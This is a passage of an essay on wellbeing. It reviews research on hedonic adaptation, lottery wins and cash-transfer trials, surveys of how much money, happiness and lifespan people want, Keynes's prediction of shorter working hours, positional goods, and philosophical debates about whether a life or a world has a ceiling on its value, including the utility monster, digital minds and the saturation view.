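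Even where average wellbeing returns to its starting point, many individuals' wellbeing does not. The people who reacted most strongly to a marriage or a bereavement were often still far from their earlier level years later. After marrying, some people became lastingly more satisfied and others lastingly less, and these changes partly cancelled out in the average. Frank Fujita and Diener (2005) compared Germans' satisfaction in the first and last five years of a 17-year period. Satisfaction had changed significantly for about a quarter of them, and by three points or more on a ten-point scale for almost 9%. If people have a set point to which their wellbeing tends to return, that set point can change.

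The answer also depends on how wellbeing is measured. Maike Luhmann and colleagues (2012) combined results from 188 publications on events such as marriage, bereavement and unemployment. For most events, the effects on life evaluation were stronger and more consistent than those on emotional wellbeing.

### Lottery prizes and monthly payments

People who marry or lose a job differ in many ways from those who don't, so it's hard to isolate the effect of the event itself. Lotteries avoid most of this problem because luck decides which players win. In 2016 the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 Swedish players, including just over 400 who had won at least 1.5 million kronor (roughly $230,000) five to 22 years earlier.

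The Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* found that people who had won large lottery prizes were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing. The difference had not faded after ten years, and most large winners still had a significant part of the money. Large winners were much more satisfied with their finances, but no more satisfied with their health or relationships.

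They were also slightly happier, but the difference was not statistically significant. That isn't good evidence of adaptation, because the survey measured each person's happiness only once. The small difference could be what remains of a large early gain, or the gain may never have been large. Lindqvist suggests that people answer questions about happiness based on how they feel at the moment, and questions about satisfaction based on what they think they can demand of life.

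The effect on satisfaction is lasting but small. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 0.034 standard deviations for each $100,000 won. If the effect grew in proportion to the prize, a million dollars would add about a third of a standard deviation, little more than half the smallest difference the 1978 study could detect.

*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial run by OpenResearch with 3,000 low-income Americans aged 21 to 40. From November 2020 to October 2023, a randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month and the others, the control group, received $50. In the first year, stress in the $1,000 group was lower than in the control group by almost a tenth of a standard deviation. By the second year there was no significant difference, and in the third the $1,000 group reported slightly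 more stress, though this could easily be chance. Averaged over the whole trial, with more weight on the later years, any improvement in mental health was at most 0.028 standard deviations.

The recipients' ability to afford food followed the same course, improving greatly in the first year before the gain disappeared. A hedonic treadmill, in which people get used to having more money, might explain why the money stops lifting their mood, but it is a poor explanation for why they again struggle to buy food.

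OpenResearch's *How Does Unconditional Cash Affect Health?* suggests that rising food prices and the end of pandemic aid may have helped shrink the difference between recipients and the control group. Both changes also affected the control group, so they can explain the shrinking difference only if they hurt recipients more or made the payments less useful. US prices rose by about 18% during the trial, so the last $1,000 still bought about 85% as much as the first. Miller and colleagues also suggest that recipients may have taken on higher rents and debt payments that they might struggle to keep up as the money ended.

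The German trial by Bohmann and colleagues had a very different result. They gave 107 people €1,200 a month for three years and compared them with 1,580 people who did not receive it. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone at the start and had modest incomes. An index of mental health and wellbeing improved by 0.38 standard deviations relative to the control group during the payments, and the difference was still 0.36 a year and a half after they stopped.

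Only the gain in satisfaction with income clearly wore off. It fell from 0.68 standard deviations after six months to 0.35 after three years, though the payments had not changed. Satisfaction with work did not improve much until the second half of the trial. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that recipients got used to the money itself, but that the changes they made with it, such as seeing friends more and sleeping better, outlasted the payments. Savings may also have helped, since recipients were still better off after the payments ended. They had put aside about €455 a month more than they otherwise would have, or some €16,000 over the three years.

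The German results also show how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Recipients' satisfaction with their health hardly changed from its starting level (−0.02 standard deviations), while the control group's fell by 0.31, so the payments had prevented a decline. The recipients' figures alone might suggest that the money had no effect or that any benefit had worn off.

The gap between the two trials is probably not due to chance. Bohmann and colleagues note that the American payments went to households with an average of three members, while each German recipient had full control of the money. The Americans were also poorer, had a weaker safety net and cut back on work, which the Germans did not. Any of these differences might matter, but two trials are too few to tell which. The German participants also knew whether they were receiving the money, and about half had favoured a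 basic income from the start, so some may have exaggerated its benefits. Bohmann and colleagues tested for this and think it probably doesn't explain the results.

### A moving reference point

A simple equation shows what adaptation implies over time. Let x be a person's living standard in a given year and R her reference point, the living standard that she has come to regard as normal. F is how far her feelings are above their usual level:

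F = x − R

Each year the reference point closes some fraction λ (the Greek letter lambda) of the gap:

next year's R = R + λ(x − R)

Suppose λ is one half and her living standard x and reference point R both start at 10. If her living standard rises to 12 and stays there, F is 2 in the first year. Her reference point then moves to 11, so F falls to 1, then to 0.5, and eventually almost to zero. If her living standard instead rises by 2 every year, F goes from 2 to 3 to 3.5 and approaches 4, which is the yearly rise divided by λ. Continual improvement keeps her above her usual level, but she doesn't keep feeling better and better, and she gradually returns to that level if the improvements stop.

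With partial adaptation, some share k of each improvement never fades:

F = k(x − 10) + (1 − k)(x − R)

The table compares complete adaptation with a case in which a tenth of each improvement lasts.

| Value of F in year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rise, complete adaptation | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A rise every year, complete adaptation | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
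| One rise, a tenth lasts | 2 | 1.1 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A rise every year, a tenth lasts | 2 | 3.1 | 3.75 | 5.6 | 13.6 |

Someone who adapts completely to improvements and someone who keeps a tenth of each gain look much alike for the first three years. After 50 years of steady improvement, the person who keeps a tenth is more than three times as far above her starting point as the person who adapts completely. A study that follows people for a few years could find that 90% of a gain disappears, but that would be weak evidence about the effect of decades of progress.

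Under this equation, Easterlin's flat trends could also have another explanation. Suppose x is log income, an extra unit of F adds 0.4 points on the ladder, adaptation is complete, and λ is one half. If income grew 2% a year, people would stay only 0.016 points above their usual level. National surveys would show no trend, even though every raise pleased the person who got it.

### Why would feelings adapt at all?

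In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2005) treat happiness as a measuring instrument that evolution shaped to help people choose. In their example, a hunter-gatherer decides where to look for fruit by comparing how happy she expects each option to make her. Her brain can produce only a limited range of happiness, which they set at 0 to 1, and she cannot tell two options apart when their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount.

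If the range had no limits, happiness could rise so steeply with the harvest that she would notice even tiny differences. With a limited range, a steep rise at one point leaves less room for a rise anywhere else, so the steep part has to be where it helps her choose. Rayo and Becker prove that the best arrangement in their model is a single step. Writing V for happiness, y for the harvest and ŷ for a threshold,

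V(y) = 1 if y ≥ ŷ, and V(y) = 0 if y < ŷ.

The threshold lies between the average harvest from the best option and the average from the worst option she could mistake for the best. The finer the differences she can perceive, the closer the threshold is to the best option's average.

Suppose a woman picks fruit each day and her happiness is 1 if her harvest reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. One grove yields 50 pieces of fruit on average and another yields 45, both with a standard deviation of 10. If her threshold is 47.5, she reaches it about 60% of the time in the first grove and 40% in the second, so her expected happiness differs by 0.20. If her threshold is still 20, from a time when fruit was scarce, she reaches it 99.9% of the time in the first grove and 99.4% in the second, a difference of 0.005. She would then be happy almost every day in either grove, but her happiness would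 hardly help her tell which was better.

So the threshold has to move as her prospects change. When it matches her expected harvest, she exceeds it about half the time in both a poor valley and a rich one, and her average happiness is about the same. She can predict her harvest from her own past harvests and from other people's, which would explain why people care about relative income. The model also implies that her envy fades if her neighbours permanently start to gather more, because she gets used to their success.

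Rayo and Becker's account explains why adaptation could be useful, but its predictions fit only some of the evidence. Under their account, someone who learns her new prospects correctly should adapt completely to any permanent change, but the panel studies found little adaptation to disability or to long unemployment among men. Rayo and Becker also describe traits that would have suited the environment of early hunter-gatherers, and say that their approach is relevant only if people still have those traits.

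Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, looked for similar advantages in computer simulations. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Each agent learned from a reward f with three parts:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the reward from the task itself, Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, and ρ is a fixed aspiration level. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts. The second part models habituation by making an outcome count for less once the agent expects it. The third compares every outcome with the aspiration level.

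The agents moved around a grid of 49 squares, earning 1 point for each step spent on a square with food and losing 1 on squares with poison. The researchers tried many combinations of weights and aspiration levels and kept the best agent of each type. In one test the food stayed in place for 2,500 steps. In another, which lasted 5,000 steps, it moved every 1,250.

| What the agent's reward included | Average points, food stays | Average points, food moves |
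|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Expectation only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped an agent find food at the far end of a row of four squares. The agent had an aspiration level of 0.95, so an empty square gave it a reward of −0.95, and it soon moved on to squares it had not tried. A second agent with only the task reward got 0 from every empty square and wandered back and forth. When the food later moved, the first agent got −0.95 at the old location and left quickly, while the second agent was slow to stop valuing that square.

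If f stands for happiness, as Dubey and colleagues suppose for the sake of argument, the better learners were less happy. At an aspiration level of 0.95, food worth 1 point produced a reward of only 0.05. Agents with only the expectation term got small boosts in happiness on their first few visits to the food, then settled at a steady level, much like the hedonic treadmill. Very low aspirations kept agents content but made them poor at the task. At a level of −0.1, an empty square gave a positive reward, so the agent would probably never find the food. Very high aspirations also hurt performance, because every square the agent visited seemed bad.

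The simulations somewhat favored the agents that habituate and compare, because the ordinary agents explored mostly at random. Programmers have other ways to encourage exploration, such as a bonus for visiting new places. Dubey and colleagues also chose the aspiration level that worked best in each environment, which a real learner would have to discover or inherit. The simulations show that habituation and comparison can help a learner, but other mechanisms might have helped human ancestors just as much.

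### Wanting more without feeling better

Adaptation affects how people feel about what they have, but it doesn't necessarily make them want less. In Rayo and Becker's example, a gatherer is no happier on average in a rich valley than in a poor one, but in both she chooses the grove with more fruit.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues found that wanting a reward and liking it are also separate in the brain. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, stop seeking food and starve unless someone feeds them. But they still lick their lips when researchers put sugar water in their mouths. Extra dopamine can make rats work harder for sugar without any sign that they enjoy it more. Human desires for money or status involve much more than dopamine, so the experiments show only that wanting and liking can be separate, as they are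 for the addict in Parfit's example.

Hedonic adaptation is weak evidence that preferences can be fully satisfied. A person whose mood returns to normal after every raise may want the next one as much as she wanted the last. If her reference point rises with her income, she may never reach an income she considers enough.

The fact that she keeps wanting more also doesn't show that endlessly providing it would make her feel better. If she adapts completely to each improvement, a steady stream of them keeps her feelings a fixed distance above normal, and maintaining that distance can be enormously expensive. If each step has to double her income, as the logarithmic curve suggests, 30 years of yearly steps would take about a billion times her original income. For a hedonist, though not for a desire theorist, the only benefit of almost all that income would be to maintain a feeling that never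 grows.

People adapt to some changes more than others, so what an AI system provides may matter more than how much it provides. Preventing a disability or helping someone back to work should do more lasting good than an equally welcome change that the person will soon take for granted. The German trial suggests that money can also have lasting effects when people use it to change how they live.

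It may be possible to change the range of feeling itself. The philosophers David Pearce and Mark Walker argue that drugs or genetic engineering could raise people's normal level of happiness. Twin studies give this some support, with estimates that genes account for roughly half of the differences in happiness between people. Critics dispute the estimate because twins' similar looks or talents may lead others to treat them alike. In Rayo and Becker's model, happiness has an upper limit because a brain capable of stronger feelings would need more resources to grow and run. Those extra demands mattered a great deal to hunter-gatherers, but medicine or technology might one day make them manageable.

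This would be a reason to develop such treatments, and perhaps to spend heavily on them, but it would not make another doubling of income any more effective. It would also raise the problem of systems that change what people want as well as how they feel. Another danger, suggested by the simulated agents that were content with empty squares, is that people who felt equally good about everything might stop learning or looking after themselves. To avoid this, Pearce proposes raising the whole scale while keeping the differences between good and bad experiences. In Rayo and Becker's model, adding the same amount of happiness to every outcome changes no choices, so the gatherer would still prefer the better grove and would be happier in both.

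## How much do people say they want?

Someone who gets used to every raise may still decide that she has enough money, but introductory economics textbooks usually assume that people's wants are unlimited. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the social psychologist Bain quotes one by the economist Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors, who attribute scarcity to unlimited wants combined with limited resources. Bain found that such textbooks offer only anecdotes, or no evidence at all, that wants are unlimited.

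Many economists may not literally believe that human wants are unlimited. A journal editor who rejected one of Bain's papers told him that very few do. Scarcity doesn't require unlimited wants, because resources are scarce whenever people want more than is available.

### A lottery with equal odds

In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that they used a hypothetical lottery because people might otherwise name a modest sum, imagining the long hours or risky investments that a larger one would take. Participants chose one of eight prizes, starting at $10,000 and rising tenfold each time to $100 billion, with the same odds of winning each. Someone with unlimited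 wants should choose $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

In every country, only a minority did so, from 8% to 39%. In 86% of countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. CORDIS's *So you want to be very rich?* reports that most Americans chose far more, roughly $100 million or above.

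People who chose the top prize tended to be younger, live in cities, and value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries that focus more on the group and accept more inequality. Almost 40% of Indonesians chose the top prize, compared with fewer than 20% of people in the UK. The University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes that China was an exception to this pattern, with few people choosing the top prize. A country's level of economic development made no difference.

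Even limited wants can add up to more than the world produces. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* reports the researchers' calculation that $1 million spread over 40 years is $25,000 a year. Providing that to eight billion people would take $200 trillion a year. *Economic possibilities for our grandchildren reloaded* (Sarracino and Slater, 2025) puts the world's output in 2021 at $101 trillion, about half that amount. Providing everyone with $10 million on the same terms would take about twenty times the 2021 output.

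It is also unclear why anyone turned down the larger prizes. Someone whose wants are fully met at $10 million would be just as well off with $100 billion, because she could leave the rest in the bank. People who chose less may have thought that great wealth would do harm, perhaps by attracting thieves or spoiling friendships. Or they may have answered as if asked how much they would need, and felt that a bigger number sounded greedy. Choosing $100 billion doesn't prove that someone's wants are unlimited either, since people gave up nothing by choosing it.

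Some people may want the money for others. Those who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would use it to help people, although they did not rank helping others any higher among their values. If they meant it, they could want only a modest amount for themselves and still choose the top prize.

### Ten goods and the good life

Economists responded to the lottery results by citing Easterlin, who had used surveys of Americans from 1975 to 1991. Interviewers showed people a list of ten goods, such as a second car and a vacation home, and asked which they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that people want about two more goods than they have, and that this gap stays the same as their incomes rise.

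In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) argue that Easterlin reached this result by using selected parts of the data. When they analysed all 11,865 respondents, about a third had no unmet wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer. But the list had only ten goods, and someone who owns them all may still want a yacht, so it makes richer people look more satisfied than they are. Comparing rich and poor people also doesn't show how one person's wants change as she gets richer, which was Easterlin's question.

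Broader questions in the same surveys avoid the first problem. Only about half of respondents said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. The proportion rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, which suggests people's desire for wealth depends partly on the society around them.

### Ideal levels of happiness, health and long life

Money is mostly a means to other things, so people might want limited amounts of it but as much health or happiness as possible. *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) compared two views of what people want when nothing stands in their way. Under the *maximization principle*, they want the highest possible level of anything good, while under the *moderation principle*, they want only a limited amount.

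Hornsey and colleagues asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions to choose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. They then repeated the survey in 27 countries and analysed answers from the 5,650 people who passed an attention check (the paper's abstract gives 6,239). In both studies, ideals mostly clustered between 70 and 80.

Two other questions had no upper limit. In the first study, the average ideal IQ was about 123, where 100 is the population average. The median desired lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing, and 120 if a magic pill kept people young forever. Even with the pill, only 29.3% wanted to live forever.

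The table shows results for some of the countries in the second study. The lifespans are medians, in years.

| Country | Average of the five ideals (0–100) | Ideal IQ | Lifespan with normal ageing | Lifespan with eternal youth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 84 | 130 | 85 | 110 |
| United States | 81 | 134 | 95 | 250 |
| Spain | 81 | 130 | 90 | 500 |
| Germany | 72 | 121 | 90 | 150 |
| Japan | 71 | 124 | 85 | 100 |
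| South Korea | 64 | 132 | 88 | 100 |

People who are moderate about one thing aren't necessarily moderate about another. Mexicans had the highest ideals on the scales but wanted only 110 years of youth, while South Koreans had the lowest ideals but wanted a higher IQ than Mexicans did.

As Hornsey and colleagues had predicted, people had lower ideals in "holistic" cultures, where traditions such as Buddhism, Confucianism and Hinduism treat good and bad experiences as interconnected. In the second study, ideals averaged 72 in those cultures and 78 elsewhere. A general Asian habit of avoiding the ends of a scale would not explain the gap, because people in Indonesia and the Philippines, which the researchers did not class as holistic, had some of the highest ideals. But the gap accounts for only about 3% of the variation between individuals, and the researchers found no reliable difference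 in what people wanted for their society.

More than a third of people in the first study chose the maximum for health, compared with fewer than a tenth for happiness. The wording may explain much of that gap. A score of 100 meant "completely healthy" on the health scale, but "only happiness, no sadness ever" on the happiness scale. A woman who wants to be able to grieve for her mother would not choose that. She might answer 80 because she wants some sadness in her life, but still welcome much greater joy on her good days.

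*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked roughly 13,000 people in 49 countries how well statements about being satisfied with life would describe an "ideal or perfect person". Only around 15% chose the maximum. About a quarter of participants were below the maximum themselves and did not wish to be happier.

Most people say they want less than the maximum under either wording, but the ranking of countries changes. In the data that Krys and colleagues analysed, northwestern Europeans had the highest ideals and Latin Americans had significantly lower ones. In the survey by Hornsey and colleagues, Mexicans and Brazilians had higher ideals than Germans and Swedes. Claims about which cultures want the most therefore deserve less trust than the finding that few people want the maximum.

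What people can imagine may also limit their ideals. Krys and colleagues found that happier countries had higher ideals, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.83 in two datasets (1 would be a perfect match). The desired lifespan of 90 is only a little above what people in many countries can already expect, and the IQ question came with a diagram whose highest label was 160. Perhaps people picture a life somewhat better than the ones they know and would raise their ideals if life improved, much as a reference point rises with income. The correlations don't prove this, because a culture that values happiness might raise both ideals and satisfaction. But if ideals rise this way, today's answers are a poor guide to what people would want after a century of progress.

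### Keynes and the 15-hour week

People who tell a researcher that $1 million would be enough don't have to act on that answer, and they may keep working long after they have the money. Working hours are a better test of behaviour, because people who have enough can take further gains as free time instead of income.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only if meeting them lifts them above others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living, but that people might soon meet their absolute needs well enough to turn to other things. He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the most advanced countries would be four to eight times higher, and suggested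 that a 15-hour week would satisfy most people's remaining urge to work. He added that it would still be reasonable for people to pursue wealth for others' sake after they had enough for themselves.

Keynes was right about growth. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, shows that British output per person in 2011 was just over five times its 1931 level. But men's paid work fell only from 2,500 hours a year to 1,840, or from about 48 hours a week to 35, still far above the 15 hours Keynes predicted. Highly educated men, who could probably best afford to work less, did slightly more paid work in 2014 than in 1974.

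Working hours have fallen much more in Japan than in the United States since the 1980s. According to JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table from a Japanese labour institute, average annual hours fell by 23% in Japan between 1985 and 2024, from 2,093 to 1,617, and by less than 5% in the United States, from 1,882 to 1,796.

Long hours do not show that wants are unlimited, as the standard formula for diminishing returns can illustrate. Suppose a worker lives on her pay, and every hour of work is equally unpleasant. If her income is c and she works h hours, each hour earns c/h. An extra unit of income is worth c^(−η) to her, so the pay for one more hour is worth

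(c/h) × c^(−η) = c^(1−η) / h.

She works until this equals the unpleasantness of the hour. Since that unpleasantness is fixed, her hours must be proportional to c^(1−η) as her wage rises over the years.

With η = 1, she never cuts her hours, however rich she becomes. With η = 2, she works a fifth of the hours when her income is five times as high. The fall of about a quarter in Britain corresponds to an η of about 1.2, whereas a 15-hour week at the same income would require about 1.7. Both values are above 1, so her utility has a ceiling in either case, but she may still be far enough below it for long hours to be worthwhile. This calculation is too crude to be an estimate of η, because it ignores taxes and savings, and because employers often set hours.

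People have also taken more free time than weekly working hours show, mostly in old age. Crafts calculates that a 20-year-old man in 2011 could expect 16.4 years of retirement, compared with 4.7 in 1931. His expected lifetime hours of leisure and housework were 58% higher, slightly more than the 53% that Crafts thinks Keynes would have predicted. Leisure alone rose by 42%, less than the 56.5% on Keynes's assumptions, because men now do more housework. People work so much before retirement partly because they need to save for a long one.

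Sarracino and Slater suggest another reason, which they call defensive consumption. People buy air filters because of pollution and alarms because of crime, and work longer to pay for them. They may only want the clean air and safe streets they had before.

### Goods that growth cannot supply

Keynes's relative needs may also keep people working. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch drew attention to positional goods, which are valuable because few people can have them. Factories can make a phone for everyone, but if a town of a hundred families has only ten houses overlooking the sea, ninety families must live without the view. If every family's income doubles, the richest ten can still outbid the rest, and the houses cost more. One family can get a view by working longer than its neighbours, but if all hundred work longer, they all have less free time and ninety still have no view.

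A person's positional want can be satiable even though not everyone's can be satisfied at once. A man who wants only to be among the richest tenth of his country has enough once he gets there, but the other nine tenths cannot join him, however much the economy grows. Some people who chose the $100 billion prize may have wanted to be the richest person in the world, and giving everyone $100 billion would not satisfy that want.

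## Is there a limit to how good a life or a world can be?

In the survey by Hornsey and colleagues, the typical person wanted to live to 90. But people can want less than would benefit them, so the survey doesn't show whether a life of 900 years could be ten times as good as one of 90, or whether the extra centuries would add almost nothing. That depends on what makes a life go well, and the three main theories of wellbeing differ on this.

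### Ceilings on a single life

Rayo and Becker suppose that a brain can produce only a limited range of happiness. If so, then for a hedonist there is a limit to how good each day can be, but a lifetime has a limit only if everyone must die by some age. If the limit is 10 points a day, the best possible 80-year life is worth 292,000 points, and the best possible 160-year life is worth twice that.

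In 1997 the philosopher Roger Crisp imagined a soul choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who lived to 77, and the life of an oyster that feels only faint pleasure but can live as long as it likes. If pleasures simply add up, and one of Haydn's days is worth a thousand of the oyster's, the oyster has the better life after 77,000 years. Someone who would still choose Haydn has to deny that faint pleasures can add up to any total. John Stuart Mill denied it because he held that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that no amount of a lower pleasure makes up for losing a higher one.

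On a desire theory, whether a life can keep getting better depends on how we count satisfied desires. If wellbeing is the share of a person's desires that are satisfied, it cannot exceed 100%, and someone with few desires may get there easily. If every satisfied desire adds to wellbeing, there is no limit as long as the person keeps forming and satisfying new ones, but this also implies that Parfit's addict benefits every morning from satisfying a craving for the drug. On an objective list theory, the answer depends on the item. There is always more mathematics to learn, but a person has time for only so many close friends.

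At present these theories mostly support the same goals, such as health, education and enough money. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that they would support different goals for a civilisation able to design new kinds of mind. A hedonist might judge the life of a machine in permanent bliss, with no friends and no freedom, to be close to perfect, even though it might be nearly worthless on an objective list theory.

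### Repetition and finished projects

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a life can go on too long. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who has reached the age of 342 by drinking an elixir. She has done everything that a woman of her character could care about. She is bored and cold, and she refuses another dose. Williams thought that people need projects to give them a reason to go on living, and that anyone with a settled character would eventually finish or tire of theirs. If they changed enough to take up entirely new projects, they might no longer see that future life as their own. The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that many pleasures are repeatable. After a suitable interval, people can enjoy a good meal or a favourite piece of music again, however often they have enjoyed it before.

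As a made-up example, suppose a woman can have a thousand kinds of good experience. The first experience of each kind is worth 1 point, and each repetition is worth 90% of the one before. The total from any one kind approaches 10 points, so her life cannot be worth more than 10,000. At one experience a day, she would need about 120 years to have each kind 44 times, which would give her 99% of that limit. If Fischer is right that some kinds never lose their value, there is no limit. Even if every kind does lose value, the limit rises if she can acquire new kinds, and a mind with ten thousand kinds would have a limit of 100,000.

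Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what would be left to live for once technology had solved every practical problem. Drugs or brain modifications could abolish the feeling of boredom, but a life might still become less interesting. Small children discover that objects persist and that other people have minds, and few later discoveries are as momentous. If that kind of interest is part of a good life, extra centuries may add less and less. But Bostrom also considers minds that grow to grasp things once beyond them. He imagines a series of ever more expensive treatments, each adding more years of healthy life, which would give even the very rich something worth buying.

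Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft paper by MacAskill, presents a choice between reliving the best possible moment forever, without boredom, and living through many different wonderful experiences. MacAskill expects most people to choose the variety. In a comment on MacAskill's forum post about the paper, Paolo Lammens objected that nobody can really imagine repetition without boredom, so people who choose variety may be trying to avoid a boredom that the example rules out, rather than valuing variety for its own sake. That worry seems fair, and it also applies to Elina Makropulos.

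Some evidence also suggests that the best moments are far better than ordinary ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, though Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect he was exaggerating. Memories of intensity are a rough measure at best. But all these reports come from human brains, which are much alike, and other minds might be capable of much more.

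### The utility monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick used that possibility to argue against utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total wellbeing. He imagined a "utility monster" that gains more wellbeing from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. Utilitarians would apparently have to give the monster everything.

How much a utility monster should get depends on how fast its gains from extra resources diminish. Suppose each of eight billion people has logarithmic utility, so that a person with c units gains about 1/c from the next one. Total utility is highest when another unit would add the same amount whoever received it. If the monster gains a constant 0.01 from every unit, each person should get 100 units and the monster should get the rest. If the economy then grows a thousandfold, all the growth should go to the monster. But if the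 monster also has logarithmic utility, a thousand times as strong as a person's, it should get only as much as a thousand people combined, or about one eight-millionth of the total resources.

Parfit doubted that we can put much trust in our intuitions about the utility monster, because nobody can imagine a life millions of times as good as a human one. Carl Shulman and Bostrom tried to make such a life easier to imagine in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). A digital mind, which runs on a computer, might benefit more than we do without having better experiences. If it ran a thousand times as fast as a brain, it could live through a thousand years of good experience in one calendar year. It might also be cheap to run, easy to please, or free of the pains that animals evolved to feel. It could also be copied, which affects how resources should be divided. Suppose each digital mind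 has a thousand times a person's logarithmic utility. One such mind would barely reduce anyone's share, but in a world of eight billion people, eight million of these minds should get half of everything if the aim is to maximize total utility.

Shulman and Bostrom do not conclude that humans should make way for such minds. Someone can accept that a being would benefit enormously and still think that people have rights to what they own, or that nobody is obliged to create the being. Still, a ceiling on human wellbeing doesn't guarantee a ceiling on the wellbeing that resources could produce.

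### More people

The same question arises for a world with many lives. On the total view, which most utilitarians hold, the value of a world is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so another happy life always makes it better. Even if there is a limit to how good one life can be, adding happy lives can raise the total without limit. *Population Ethics*, an article on Utilitarianism.net, notes that the debate over this view affects practical questions such as how much to worry about human extinction.

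The total view implies that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller population that is far better off. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. For example, ten billion people at a wellbeing level of 100 have a total of 1,000 billion, but 1,001 billion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 1,001 billion. Defenders of the total view reply that people can't intuitively grasp such large numbers, and that every rival view has repugnant conclusions too. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory can meet all of a short list of conditions that nearly everyone finds compelling.

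Thomas Hurka (1983) suggested instead that an additional life adds less value when the population is already large. Yew-Kwang Ng (1989) worked out a version in which the value of a world is average wellbeing multiplied by a function of population that levels off, though he himself preferred the total view. For example, with n people in billions,

value = average wellbeing × 10n / (n + 10).

A population of ten billion at level 100 then has a value of 100 × 5 = 500. Doubling the population raises the value to 667, and no population at that level can have a value above 1,000. A population at level 1 can't have a value above 10, however large it is, so the repugnant conclusion does not follow.

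The view has a problem when people are added to an existing population. Suppose we add one billion people who suffer, at level −10, to the ten billion at level 100. The average falls to 90 and the value to 471. If we instead add 90 billion people with slightly good lives, at level 1, the average falls to 10.9 and the value to 99. The view therefore implies that it is better to add the people who suffer, which Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion. A defender can answer that both additions lower the value from 500, so the view recommends neither if there is a third option. This answer doesn't help when the two additions are the only options.

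### More of the same

On the saturation view, which MacAskill developed with Christian Tarsney, the value of an additional experience depends on how many similar ones already exist. The view places all possible kinds of experience on a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up a small patch, but each further one in the same patch adds less brightness, up to a limit. The value of a world is the total brightness, minus a similar total for bad experiences. Suppose the limit for a patch is 1, and a million experiences of one kind bring it to 0.5 while two million bring it to 0.67. Then a million experiences of each of two very different kinds are worth 1, compared with 0.67 for two million of the same kind.

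On the total view, the best use of resources is probably to find the most efficient kind of happy mind and copy it as many times as possible. MacAskill thinks such a world would be impoverished, even if every mind in it were blissful. Copies still count under the saturation view, and the second adds almost as much as the first, because it takes a great many to saturate a patch.

Critics, including Elliott Thornley, object that nobody benefits from the variety. In his responses to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill concedes to Thornley that moving from a world of identical blissful lives to a more varied one can leave someone worse off and no one better off. He compares this to choosing a varied life for oneself, in which some moments are less good than the single best moment would have been. He adds that anyone who values art or knowledge apart from its benefit to people has to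 accept something similar. *The Reified Referent* rejects the idea that a change can improve a world if no individual gains from it.

Tobias Häberli raised a serious difficulty for this view. If ten million similar experiences already exist in a distant galaxy, then with the numbers above, another million here adds less than 0.01, compared with 0.5 if that galaxy were empty. The same holds for pain, so another torture adds almost nothing bad to a world that already contains enough similar torture, though it is just as terrible for the victim. MacAskill grants that some of the view's implications for very bad worlds are hard to accept, but thinks that any view that avoids fanaticism (preferring a tiny chance of an enormous gain to the certainty of a large one) will have similar implications.

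The saturation view avoids the repugnant conclusion only by assuming that barely good experiences make up a small part of the range of possible experiences. Lammens considers this assumption arbitrary. A reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that a life full of ups and downs can be barely good overall and still be as varied as any other. MacAskill's preferred version counts experiences instead of whole lives, so it would count the ups and downs separately. That weakens the objection, but it does not explain why mild pleasures should be less varied than intense ones.

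### Enough

Sufficiency views concern a different limit, the point at which a person's claim on others ends. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally about money is whether each person has enough, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether some have more than others. By "enough" he meant an amount that a person can reasonably be content with, even if they might enjoy having more.

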